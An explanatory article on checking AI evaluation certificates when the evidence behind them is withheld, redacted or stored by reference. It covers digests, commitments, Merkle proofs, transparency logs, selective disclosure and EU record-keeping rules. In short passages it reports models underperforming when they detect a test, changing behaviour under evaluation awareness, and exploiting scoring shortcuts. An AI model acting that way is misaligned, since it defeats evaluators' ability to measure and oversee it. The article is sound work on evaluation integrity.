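# Verifying AI evaluation certificates when the evidence is withheld, redacted or stored by reference

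## What is an AI evaluation certificate, and what does verifying one involve?

An AI evaluation certificate is a signed statement that a named AI system obtained a stated result under a stated test procedure. An AI company, a government institute or a hired testing firm issues it. A relying party is anyone who acts on the certificate without having taken part in the test, such as a hospital choosing a chatbot or a regulator considering a release. To verify the certificate, the relying party checks the statement against the evidence, which consists of the transcripts, test items, scoring code, run settings and the model's identity. Often the relying party can see only some of this evidence, or none.

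### Running an evaluation

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores its responses. Many evaluations measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release.

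The working steps are much the same either way. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets them out for automated tests. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan. The evaluator decides what to measure and picks test items that bear on it, then sets a protocol that covers which items to include, how to word the prompts, what settings to run the model on and how to score the answers. Code then sends each item to the model and logs the reply. Where no simple program can tell a good answer from a bad one, a second language model often grades the answers against a written rubric, and people check a sample of its grades. The evaluator does a few small runs to catch bugs before starting the full run, which produces a headline number and a large set of logs.

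That number depends on more than the model, so a reader learns very little from a model's name and score without a description of the set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) emphasizes the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code that surround a model while it works) and the budget. In one set of hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher budget.

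### What goes into the certificate

At a minimum, the issuer names the system and its version, describes the procedure, gives the result, and adds its own name and the date. There is no agreed format. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 25 earlier works, proposes a fuller list that also covers how much access the evaluator had and who reviewed the work.

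*AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents checkable identities, includes something close to an evaluation certificate. Its sample credential contains an agent's score of 0.785 on a named version of a public test, a link to the full report and a fingerprint of the dataset, all signed by the issuer. *Beyond Training* (2026), however, examined evaluation services from three cloud vendors, including Amazon and Google, and found that none of them cryptographically signs its results.

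A certificate differs from a system card, which describes a whole AI system and the conditions under which it should operate. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that a buyer can receive many such documents and still not know which configuration the developer tested. A certificate also differs from a benchmark score, which is a number on a shared test set that no issuer vouches for. Benchmark scores are also hard to interpret, because safety benchmarks duplicate one another and models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test, as Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

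Certification in the legal or regulatory sense is a judgement that something meets a requirement. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the international standard's wording, under which an attestation is a statement that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of specified requirements. An evaluation certificate need not involve any requirement; a failure rate of 2.4% is neither a pass nor a fail until somebody sets a threshold. Nor does a company's certification necessarily concern a model's behaviour. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard that CEPA, a think tank, describes, covers how a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and responds to problems, and private firms audit against it. (Computer engineers use "attestation" more narrowly, for a signed report, often produced by hardware, of what software ran on what inputs. The word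 has that sense from here on.)

### An invented example

For example, a testing firm might run 500 conversations in which a simulated user presses a chat model for help it should refuse. A judge model marks each conversation pass or fail. If the chat model fails 12, or 2.4%, the firm signs a certificate recording that result.

| What the invented certificate states | Records that would prove it |
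|---|---|
| System: Model X, version 3.1 | A fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the instructions and safeguards it ran with, and a log tying them to the test |
| Procedure: 500 conversations, graded by a judge model | The test items, the protocol, the scoring code and its version, the judge's rubric |
| Result: 12 failures, 2.4% | All 500 transcripts, with the judge's log for each |
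| Issuer and date | The signature, and a dated list of every run, including the ones the firm did not report |

Even with all of that information, 2.4% is an estimate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), proposes that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. Its example is 83 successes in 100, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The same calculation for the invented certificate gives roughly 1.4% to 4.1%.

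### Digests, signatures and commitments

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one. Under SHA-256, the most common method, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the invented certificate includes the digest of the transcript file, a relying party who later obtains the file can recompute the digest and compare the two to detect any change, even a single altered comma.

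The digest gives no assurance about what the file contains. For example, the dataset digest in *AgentDID*'s sample credential begins e3b0c44, as does the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. This is surely a placeholder, but a signature over it would still be valid.

A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a key. The issuer signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. If someone edits the invented certificate from 12 failures to 2, the old signature no longer matches. The reader still has to find out by other means whose key it is. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype that signs records of how a model was trained, the platform signs everything with one key of its own, so a valid signature identifies the platform and not the engineer who submitted the job.

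A commitment fixes hidden data now so that its owner can reveal it later and others can check that it hasn't changed. Suppose the invented testing firm wants to show that it settled on its 500 items before it saw the model, without publishing them. It joins the items to a long random number, computes the digest of the two together, and publishes only that digest. Later it gives an auditor the items and the random number, together called the opening, and the auditor recomputes the digest and compares it with the published one. The random number prevents guessing. If the firm had committed to its failure count by publishing the digest of "12" alone, anyone could have computed the digest of every number from 0 to 500 and found the match.

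Commitments are well suited to test answers. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, includes a planned mode that stores the expected answers as commitments, so the team building the agent cannot read them but the testing software can verify against them. Commitments can also make changes to the test set-up detectable. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a public agency that scores grant applications with AI signs a list of digests covering the approved model, rubric, prompt and software. The agency places the list in a transparency log, a public append-only record that exposes later changes or deletions, so it cannot revise the set-up unnoticed.

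### Five checks

With these tools a relying party can put five separate questions to a certificate:

1. Who signed it?
2. Has anyone altered the records since the issuer fixed them? (integrity)
3. Do the records settle the claim, so that someone else can recompute the result? (sufficiency)
4. Do the records include every run they were supposed to include? (coverage)
5. Does the test measure what the certificate claims?

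It matters who signs a certificate, because a signature doesn't make the signer honest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates developers' unverified reports of their own evaluations as providing very little confidence by themselves. ISED Canada asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer for the same reason.

Cryptography is best at checking integrity. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a format for recording evaluations of AI agents, includes a demonstration in which someone edits a record's recommendation from "block" to "pass", and the verification software rejects the edited copy on three separate grounds. According to the specification, matching digests do not establish that a claim marked as proven is true. They also do not establish that the records came from a real run, because a digest can be computed for a fabricated transcript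 too.

Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the claim being checked. If the invented firm releases only its 500 pass-or-fail labels, a reader can count the 12 failures and confirm the arithmetic, but would need the transcripts and the rubric to check that the judge model graded correctly. Recomputing a result from records is also different from running the test again. Model outputs vary between runs even with the randomness setting at zero, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so a faithful rerun of the invented test might produce 10 failures or 15 without contradicting the certificate.

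Coverage is hard to check because even honest evaluators produce many runs that they never report. The network's guide tells them to alternate small debugging runs with larger ones, and to tag each log so that readers can tell debugging runs from the final test. A less honest issuer can exploit this practice. If the invented firm drew five fresh sets of 500 conversations and published only the best result, chance alone would lower the count from 12 to about 8, and the published record would still be authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same distinction between authentic and comprehensive certificates, since a developer can delete an inconvenient certificate or never make it.

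Even a complete set of records does not settle whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of the capital of Laos, where picking Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome is a different task from naming it unprompted. Records can still help, as they did when METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or scoring, which they could not have found from the score alone.

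But reading transcripts can't settle every question, because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity, and scored 43% of its automated audit transcripts as cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment by the nonprofit Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an AI lab employee, though the effects were small on average. A full set of transcripts for the invented certificate could therefore confirm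 12 failures in 500 test conversations and still leave the failure rate among real customers uncertain.

### How evidence goes missing

Withheld evidence is evidence that the relying party knows exists but cannot see. Redacted evidence can be seen, but with parts removed. Evidence stored by reference is kept outside the certificate, which contains only a pointer to it and, usually, a digest. These categories overlap in practice. For example, the invented firm might keep its transcripts on its own server, black out the names in them, and let only one regulator log in.

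Issuers withhold evidence for four main reasons. Transcripts can contain personal data, which is why *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* calls for redaction to be built in before evaluators share audit evidence. Some test material is dangerous, such as questions and answers about building weapons, or a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. Test items lose their value once they leak into the training data of later models, so the testing company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results and keeps the items private. Developers also protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company will not publish.

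Audrey Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, describes the resulting problem from an outsider's perspective. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, wrote the post in August after SpaceXAI asked for help in releasing its "For You" recommendation engine. Publishing the running weights could have led to fraud and would not have shown which system was released. Tang sees the same problem in how labs release models. A lab publishes a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) and invites auditors in, perhaps with open-source inspection tools. Yet no outsider can confirm that the system under inspection is the one the public uses, or that the transcript is complete.

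*Silent Updates* (2026) supports the complaint about identity. It compared how providers document their models and found that none documented a way for an outsider to verify that the model answering a request is the one in the evaluation document. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed snapshot, but outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word that this snapshot is the one answering.

Tang's remedy has three steps. First, the lab publishes a digest for each version it deploys, as makers of operating systems do. Second, it records the system-card tests, with complete transcripts, inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor. Third, it places an identical copy of the model in escrow, for release on a preset schedule, for example once public models surpass it on every tracked risk. Tang offers this as an untested sketch. The first two steps help people check which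 system was tested and whether the record of the run is complete and unaltered, though a lab could still rehearse the tests elsewhere beforehand. The escrow lets people check everything, but possibly years after they had to decide whether to rely on the result. Until the release, Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can show, without releasing a committed model's weights, that the model produced a particular output.

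## What can be checked when the evidence is stored by reference?

Suppose the invented testing firm stores its evidence by reference: it packs its 500 transcripts into one file on its own server, then signs a certificate that includes the file's address and SHA-256 digest. A hospital that wants to check the file does four things:

1. It checks the signature, to be sure that the firm signed this digest.
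2. It downloads the file from the address.
3. It runs SHA-256 on the download.
4. It compares the result with the digest in the certificate.

This check takes seconds on a laptop, and the hospital needs only the download from the firm. If the digests differ, the hospital has a different file from the one the firm signed for. The hospital can't tell from the digests how the files differ, because a changed verdict and an extra space both produce a completely new digest.

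### Why the file needs one canonical form

Digests often differ for harmless reasons. A program reads `{"run": 137, "verdict": "fail"}` and `{"verdict": "fail", "run": 137}` as the same record, but their digests are different. A database that exports the same transcript twice may change the field order, the line endings or the encoding of an accented letter, and any of these changes makes the digest check fail even though the content is the same.

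The simplest fix is to hash and keep the file exactly as the test software first wrote it. If software has to rebuild the record later, the issuer needs a canonical form, meaning fixed rules for field order, spacing and number formats that everyone applies before hashing. RFC 8785, an internet specification, gives such rules for JSON, the format in the example above.

The issuer also has to define which bytes the digest covers. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, propose a package of records for reviewing an AI model's decision later. Their earlier definition was circular because the package contained a field for its own digest, and filling in that field changed the package. Their later version lets the issuer hash a separate archive or leave the field out of the calculation. They also reject MD5, an older hash function, as proof of integrity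 because people can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest.

### What a match leaves open

A match proves that the hospital has the same bytes the firm hashed. It doesn't prove that those bytes are true.

A matching digest also doesn't prove that the file is relevant. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) propose a format for recording the evidence behind AI answers. They report an example from their own software, which is supposed to pass source documents to a model. In 118 of 221 selected cases, an early version cut off the text containing the answer before it reached the model. A record of one of those runs could have pointed to the right document, with the right digest, and still misled a reader about what the model had read.

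The firm also decides what goes into the file, so the file can match even if the firm left out some runs. A successful download only shows that the file was available that day.

### Right bytes, wrong run

A file can match the digest in a certificate and still come from a different test. Suppose the invented firm tested versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Model X on the same 500 items, and its software attached the 3.0 transcripts to the 3.1 certificate. The hospital's download would match the digest, because the mix-up happened before the firm hashed and signed anything.

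In a binding fault, the bytes of a piece of evidence are intact, but its binding, the recorded link to the run, task, settings and model it belongs to, is wrong. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) tests whether software can catch such faults. Gao's system runs AI agents through simulated business tasks, such as refunding an order, and keeps the evidence from each run. Gao copied the evidence from six completed runs and applied eight edits separately to each, producing 48 edited "evidence views".

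| Edit, applied to six runs | Digest check alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a required file | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Put the wrong bytes under the file's name | Rejects | Rejects |
| Change which checker or model the record names, then rehash | Accepts | Rejects |
| Make the run's registration disagree with the record | Accepts | Rejects |
| Make the snapshot's scope disagree with the record | Accepts | Rejects |
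| Change the digest of the task specification, then rehash | Accepts | Rejects |
| Change the random seed, then rehash | Accepts | Rejects |
| Change which run the raw data belongs to, then rehash | Accepts | Rejects |

The digest check accepted 36 of the 48 copies, and the full check accepted none. One edit involved the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. The runs in this study used seed 7, but Gao changed the seed linked to a run and recomputed the digest over the changed record. Everything then matched its digest, even though the record described settings that the test had not used. The full check can catch this because it compares the record with a declaration of the task and settings, which the software sealed before the agent started.

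The figure of 36 in 48 reflects Gao's choice of edits, not how often binding faults happen in practice. Six of the eight edits were binding faults, so a digest check was certain to miss about three quarters of the edits. The study does show that binding faults are easy to make and that a sealed declaration exposes them.

The invented firm could easily protect itself against mix-ups. It would write the model version, item number, run number and judge version into every transcript before hashing it, and put the same model, judge and run details in the signed certificate for readers to compare. A dishonest firm could still write the same false version number in both places.

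### One digest for 500 transcripts

If all the transcripts are in a single file, the hospital has to download all 500 to check one. A Merkle tree avoids this. The firm computes a digest for each transcript, joins the digests in pairs, and hashes each pair to get a new digest. This turns 500 digests into 250. The firm repeats the process until only one digest, called the root, is left. When a round has an odd number of digests, the last one moves to the next round unpaired. The firm puts the root in the certificate, and a change to any transcript changes the root.

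Now suppose the hospital wants to see transcript 137. The firm sends the transcript with nine other digests, which together form an inclusion proof:

| Step | The added digest covers | The result covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcript 138 | 137–138 |
| 2 | 139–140 | 137–140 |
| 3 | 141–144 | 137–144 |
| 4 | 129–136 | 129–144 |
| 5 | 145–160 | 129–160 |
| 6 | 161–192 | 129–192 |
| 7 | 193–256 | 129–256 |
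| 8 | 1–128 | 1–256 |
| 9 | 257–500 | 1–500 |

The hospital hashes transcript 137, joins the result with the first digest in the list, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining digest. If the result after the ninth digest equals the root in the certificate, the transcript belongs to the set, since a fake would produce a different root. The nine digests take up 288 bytes, and a set of a million transcripts would need only 20 digests. (In this tree, the last four transcripts need only seven.) The other 499 transcripts stay private as long as nobody can guess their contents.

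An inclusion proof covers only one transcript, so the hospital can't confirm the total of 12 failures this way without seeing all 500 records. It can test whether the firm still has the evidence by requesting transcripts at random. If 25 of the 500 had disappeared, a request for 50 would include at least one missing transcript about 93% of the time. The hospital has to choose which ones to request, since the firm would naturally choose transcripts it still has.

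### Timestamps and transparency logs

A digest has no date, and the firm can write any date on its own certificate. To get a trusted timestamp, the firm sends the digest to a separate timestamping authority, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. The authority never sees the transcripts. Its signature is evidence that the digest existed by that time, so the firm can't have rewritten the transcripts afterwards.

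The conversations themselves might be much older. To show that a test took place after a certain date, the firm can make the test depend on a value that nobody could have predicted before then. For example, it could order the test items using a random number that a public service released that morning.

A transparency log also fixes the order of entries and makes them public. The log is a Merkle tree with one leaf per entry, and its operator regularly signs the current root and the number of entries. When the invented firm submits its certificate, it receives an inclusion proof like the one above. In a log with a billion entries, the proof contains about 30 digests.

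The operator can also give a consistency proof, which shows that today's tree of, say, 1,200 entries begins with the same 1,000 entries that someone saw last month. The operator could not produce this proof if it had since deleted or altered entry 600. So if the firm tried to replace its certificate with a more flattering one, the original would remain in the log for anyone to find.

An operator could still keep two internally consistent trees and show one to the hospital and the other to a regulator. Outsiders can detect this by comparing the signed roots they have received, and some logs have independent witnesses sign each root to make this comparison routine. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates. However, an evaluation certificate's presence in a log doesn't show that its claims are true.

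### How references fail

Nobody can rebuild a transcript from a 32-byte digest, so if the invented firm deletes its files, the hospital will have a valid signature and timestamp but no transcript to read.

Ozturk and Aydiner compared a model of 252 million parameters with one of 642 million and recorded scores of 8.0% and 8.8%. They later discovered that their scoring program had accepted spurious matches, but they no longer had the outputs needed to rescore the models. They now report the two scores only as historical measurements.

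A missing file makes a claim inconclusive, but software can easily treat it as a failure. In a separate part of the AgentEval study, Gao hid the required fields in copies of 192 runs, 187 of which had met their goal. A simple checker marked all 192 copies as failures. A version that first checked whether the evidence was complete correctly marked them all as unknown.

Sometimes the file survives but the reader can't get to it, because a hosting contract has ended, a login has expired or the custodian has gone out of business. An encrypted file also becomes unreadable if the key is lost. The hospital can still confirm that the custodian has the right file if the issuer hashed the encrypted version, but if it hashed only the readable text, the hospital can't confirm anything until somebody finds the key.

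The pointer may also lead to a newer version. Ozturk and Aydiner describe a system that cites the right passage of a document that someone has since overwritten. With a digest, the reader can at least detect the change, whereas a bare web address would lead to the new text without warning.

Some storage systems, such as Git, which most programmers use to track changes to code, avoid the problem by using the digest as the file's name. A new version gets a new digest and so a new name, and the old pointer can't lead to it. The hospital can also accept a copy from anyone, because it can check the copy against the name, so the invented firm can practically leave copies with several custodians. Someone still has to keep a copy, and the reader still has to recompute the digest, since a faulty store or a dishonest operator can put the wrong bytes under the right name, as in one of Gao's edits.

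### How long the law requires people to keep records

Under *Article 18* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider of a high-risk AI system must keep certain documents for ten years after putting the system on the market or into service. These include the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the EU declaration of conformity. Annex IV lists test logs and signed, dated test reports as part of the technical documentation, so much of the evidence behind a certificate could fall under the ten-year rule.

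Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that a system generates automatically while it operates, if they control those logs. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. After six months, the logs needed to compare a certified failure rate of 2.4% with failures among real users may therefore have been deleted.

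Neither article applies yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, postponed both without changing the periods. The articles take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 18 also requires providers to keep the documents available to national authorities, but this doesn't help a hospital that wants to read them itself. Each member state must set rules for keeping the documents available if a provider goes bankrupt. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of general-purpose models who sign the EU's voluntary code must also keep detailed records of their safety and risk-management work for at least ten years.

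### When the model has been retired

Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither article requires anyone to keep the model itself running. They cite Siddiqui's earlier count of 22 model retirements at three providers, in which the median model lasted about 16 months from release to retirement and 17 lasted less than two years. The sample is small and incomplete, but the gap between 16 months and ten years is so wide that a better sample would be unlikely to close it.

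Retirement dates also depend on where a customer uses the model. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own services on 19 February 2026, while Google Cloud set a later date. A certificate should therefore name the hosting service as well as the model version. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models, but an outsider can't send questions to a model in storage.

The invented certificate depends on two models that could become unavailable. Without Model X, nobody can repeat the 500 conversations. Without the judge model, people can still grade the transcripts against the rubric, but they can't check whether the original judge would give the same verdicts again or how it would grade a slightly different transcript.

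A replacement model is a poor substitute for the original because it can decide many of the same cases differently. Ku and Siddiqui compared the answers that two older models and the replacements recommended by Groq, the company hosting them, had given to the same 50 approve-or-decline cases. Moving from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-OSS 120B reversed 19 of the 50 decisions, or 38% (95% interval 26% to 52%). Moving from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-OSS 20B reversed 32, but the older model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so almost every reversal had to be from approve to decline. Repeating a question to the same model changed the decision far less often, in only 2 of 100 combinations of model and case in each model family.

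The paper acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. The models were paired after the answers had been collected, and the newer models had a limit of 900 tokens per answer, compared with 120 for the older ones, so the longer limit may account for some of the reversals. Still, if a replacement judge found 19 failures in the invented transcripts, a reader couldn't tell whether the first judge had been too lenient or the second was stricter.

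Ku and Siddiqui propose doing the extra tests while the model still exists. The issuer repeats the same inputs to measure how much the model's answers vary, changes the inputs in ways a later reviewer is likely to ask about, and keeps every raw response. It also records whether the model is still available, in storage or gone. The number of repeats matters because even 30 identical answers are compatible with the model changing its answer about 11% of the time.

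For the invented firm, the safest choice would be a judge model with openly available weights. The firm could store a copy with the transcripts and put the digest of the weights in the certificate, so that a reviewer could run the same judge years later. If only the developer can run the judge, reviewers may never be able to answer a question that nobody tested before the model's retirement date.

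## How can part of a record be redacted without breaking the rest?

Suppose the invented testing firm wants to publish transcript 137, one of its 12 failures. The firm modelled the simulated user on a real customer, and the customer's name is still in the text. The model's reply also includes instructions for making a toxic gas. The firm needs to remove both, but its signature covers the whole file and would no longer match the edited file. A hospital that receives it can't tell this edit from one that turned a failure into a pass.

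Preparing for redaction before signing is better than having the firm sign the shortened file as a new document. With a new signature, the hospital would have to trust the firm that nothing else had changed, and nobody could redact anything once the firm had closed or lost its key.

### Signing a list of commitments

The firm splits the transcript into fields, such as a name, a paragraph or a verdict. It makes a separate commitment to each field and signs the list of commitments. To redact a field, it leaves out the text and keeps the commitment. The list stays the same, so the signature is still valid.

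*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, November 2025), a proposed internet standard, defines a format for hiding individual fields in a signed document. Each field that someone may want to hide gets its own random value, and the commitment covers the field's name as well as its content. The signed document contains the digest. To reveal the field, someone sends the opening. The reader hashes it exactly as it arrived and checks that the digest is in the signed document. The fields don't need a canonical form because nobody has to rebuild the text before hashing it.

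For transcript 137, the firm might publish the following, along with its signed list of eight digests:

| Field | What the firm publishes |
|---|---|
| Conversation number: 137 of 500 | Opening |
| Model: Model X, version 3.1 | Opening |
| User's name | A note that the firm removed a name |
| User's request | Opening |
| Model's reply, first part | Opening |
| Model's reply, dangerous passage | A note that the firm removed a hazardous passage |
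| Model's reply, last part | Opening |
| Judge's verdict: fail | Opening |

The hospital checks the signature on the list, hashes the six openings and finds all six digests in it. This shows that the visible fields have not changed since the firm signed the list, and that the firm fixed the contents of the two redacted fields at the same time. If the firm used the digest of this list as the transcript's entry in its Merkle tree, the hospital can also confirm that the redacted transcript belongs to the certificate.

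The hospital can't check the two notes, and the missing passage might be merely embarrassing. It also can't regrade the conversation, because the verdict depends mostly on the text it can't see.

If a regulator later asks for the passage, the firm sends the opening. If it matches the signed list, this is the exact text the firm committed to, so the firm can't have toned it down since. As with any digest, a match doesn't prove that the text came from a real run. The regulator learns nothing about the name, which has its own random value.

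Anthropic already uses commitments in a similar way for software vulnerabilities. It publishes a ledger of digests for findings it has reported or plans to report. Once the details of a finding are public, readers can check them against the ledger.

An opening also makes a leak more damaging, because anyone who has the stolen passage and its random value can confirm that the text is genuine. Fett and colleagues give this as a reason to store as little signed personal data as possible.

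The firm has to choose the fields before it signs. If it commits to the model's whole reply as one field, it must hide the whole reply to hide one passage. Smaller fields let it hide less text at a time but take up more space. Each needs a 32-byte digest and a 16-byte random value, so committing separately to every word of a 1,000-word transcript would add about 48 kilobytes to roughly 6 kilobytes of text. The firm also has to find every occurrence of the name, including any where the model repeats it.

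### Why a plain digest doesn't hide a name

Without the random value, an attacker can recover a redacted name the same way as the failure count of 12, by hashing every candidate. A laptop can hash a million likely names in about a second, and a fast graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in about the same time.

With a secret random value of 128 bits, the minimum that Fett and colleagues recommend, the attacker has to try each guess with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At 20 billion hashes a second, ruling out a single name would take more than 10²⁰ years.

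The random values also have to be independent of one another. If the firm used one value for all eight fields, opening any one field would reveal it, and the reader could start guessing the others.

A long text is hard to guess unless the reader already has most of it. Suppose the firm once published a plain digest of the complete transcript and now publishes the transcript with only the name blacked out. A reader can try likely names in the gap, hashing the whole file each time, until the digest matches. In the invented case, a passage of several hundred words is also missing, which prevents this because nobody could guess it exactly. But a regulator who had seen the passage could recover the name. A firm that may need to redact a transcript should therefore never publish a plain digest of the full text.

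Some proposed audit formats omit the random value. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes a format that hashes each field of an event, typically 8 to 12 fields, and signs the resulting list. Several of these fields, such as the model version or the policy in force, may have only a few possible values. Kao lets the system's designer decide how to prepare each field and warns that poor choices could undermine privacy. The designer could address this weakness by adding a random value to each field before hashing it.

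### Who can remove what

A signature scheme is redactable if someone without the signing key can remove parts of a signed text and still show a valid signature on the rest. A signed list of commitments is the simplest version, since anyone who has the openings can pass on only some of them. Other schemes compute a new signature for the remaining text, and some of these leave no trace of the removal. Leaving no trace may suit a medical file in which even the existence of an entry is sensitive. It would be a poor choice for transcript 137, because the hospital would read the two remaining parts of the reply as continuous text.

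Many schemes let the issuer mark parts that nobody may remove. In a related type, the sanitizable signature, the issuer names a party who may replace certain parts with new text. A custodian with that power could replace the dangerous passage with a milder one, so the hospital needs to know which type of signature it is checking.

With selective-disclosure credentials, a holder receives the signed document with all the openings and decides what to show each reader. If the invented firm issued its certificate this way, the holder might be the developer of Model X. The developer couldn't change a verdict without the hospital noticing, but it could leave one out if the firm had allowed verdicts to be hidden.

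The issuer decides which fields the holder can hide. Under the standard, issuers must not let holders hide anything readers need to judge whether the credential is valid, such as the issuer's name or the expiry date. For an evaluation certificate, it would be sensible to keep the model version, the conversation number and the verdict visible too.

Anyone who receives the credential from the developer can remove more openings before passing it on, because the firm's signature doesn't cover the selection of openings. To make such changes detectable, the standard offers an optional feature called key binding. The developer signs the exact selection, along with the intended reader's name and a one-time number, so the hospital can confirm that nobody has changed the selection since.

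The standard also requires the reader's software to drop hidden list items from its output, so a list of three nationalities with one hidden comes out as a list of two. If the firm stored each turn of the conversation as a list item and hid one, the hospital would see a shorter conversation with no sign of a gap. The firm should put a visible marker where the text used to be.

Redaction markers have no settled format. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a format for recording work that people and AI agents do together. The draft lists redaction markers, digests, references and encrypted storage outside the log as features the protocol should support, but leaves a full treatment of redaction and selective disclosure to future work.

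### Destroying the key and keeping the digest

The firm can also encrypt each transcript and control who gets the key. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log of AI agents' actions that works this way. The log stores the encrypted content of each action separately from a short record, which holds a digest of the content, a sequence number, the time and the name of the tool. Only the short records go into the Merkle tree.

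A reader doesn't need the key to confirm that a record belongs to the log and that nobody has altered it, but does need it to decrypt the content and check it against the digest. The operator can hide an action by withholding its key, or erase it for good by destroying every copy of the key.

Erasure is difficult in this design because the software derives its keys from one another. A master secret produces a key for each batch of actions, and each batch key produces a key for every action in the batch. This helps with audits because an auditor who needs three actions out of a thousand can get three keys and can't work out the others. But deleting a single action's key isn't enough to erase that action, because the software can derive the key again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key. By the same reasoning, the operator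 also has to make sure nobody can derive the batch key again from the master secret.

Their main tests used batches of 100. If the invented firm copied this design, erasing transcript 137 would make 99 other transcripts unreadable unless the firm first re-encrypted them under new keys. It could avoid the problem by giving each transcript its own random key. At 32 bytes each, the 500 keys would take up only 16 kilobytes.

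*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) redacts rows in an audit log by erasing their encrypted content while keeping the key. Each row includes the hash of the row before it, so deleting a row would break the chain. When a row passes its retention date, the software instead clears its encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. The chain still verifies because the hashes cover a digest of the content, not the encrypted text itself. However, anyone with the master key and an old backup of the database could still read the content. Destroying keys makes old backups unreadable too, provided that no copies of the keys survive.

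As described, neither design adds a random value to the digest of the content. After an erasure, someone could still guess a short message such as "yes, go ahead" and confirm the guess against the digest. The firm should therefore commit to the content with a random value and destroy that value along with the key.

### What the rest of the record reveals

A SHA-256 digest is always 32 bytes long, so it hides the length of the text, but encrypted text usually reveals it because it is about as long as the original. In the invented test, a refusal might take 40 words and a harmful answer 800, so anyone who saw the sizes of the 500 encrypted transcripts could pick out many of the failures. Kao raises the same problem with clinical records, where a large record may indicate a scan or a long note, and proposes audit records of a fixed size. The invented firm would similarly have to pad its encrypted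 transcripts to a common length.

The number of digests can also reveal information. If the firm adds an incident report only to failed conversations, their transcripts will have nine digests instead of eight, which identifies them as failures even if every field is hidden. Fett and colleagues recommend adding decoys, which are digests of random numbers that don't correspond to any field. Readers can't distinguish a decoy from a hidden field. Decoys are useful within a transcript but harmful in the list of transcripts, because the hospital needs to know that there are exactly 500.

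Someone who knows the testers' shifts could work out from the timestamps who ran a conversation. Fett and colleagues suggest rounding times to the day, or shifting them at random within the day, when readers shouldn't be able to link two credentials. In an evaluation record, this makes it harder to show the order of the runs.

Digests can also link different releases of the same record. Suppose the firm gives the hospital a copy of transcript 137 without the name and gives a security researcher a copy without the dangerous passage. Both copies contain the same eight digests, so the two recipients can match them and reconstruct the full transcript. The firm could make the digests differ by using new random values for each copy, but the text visible in both would still match.

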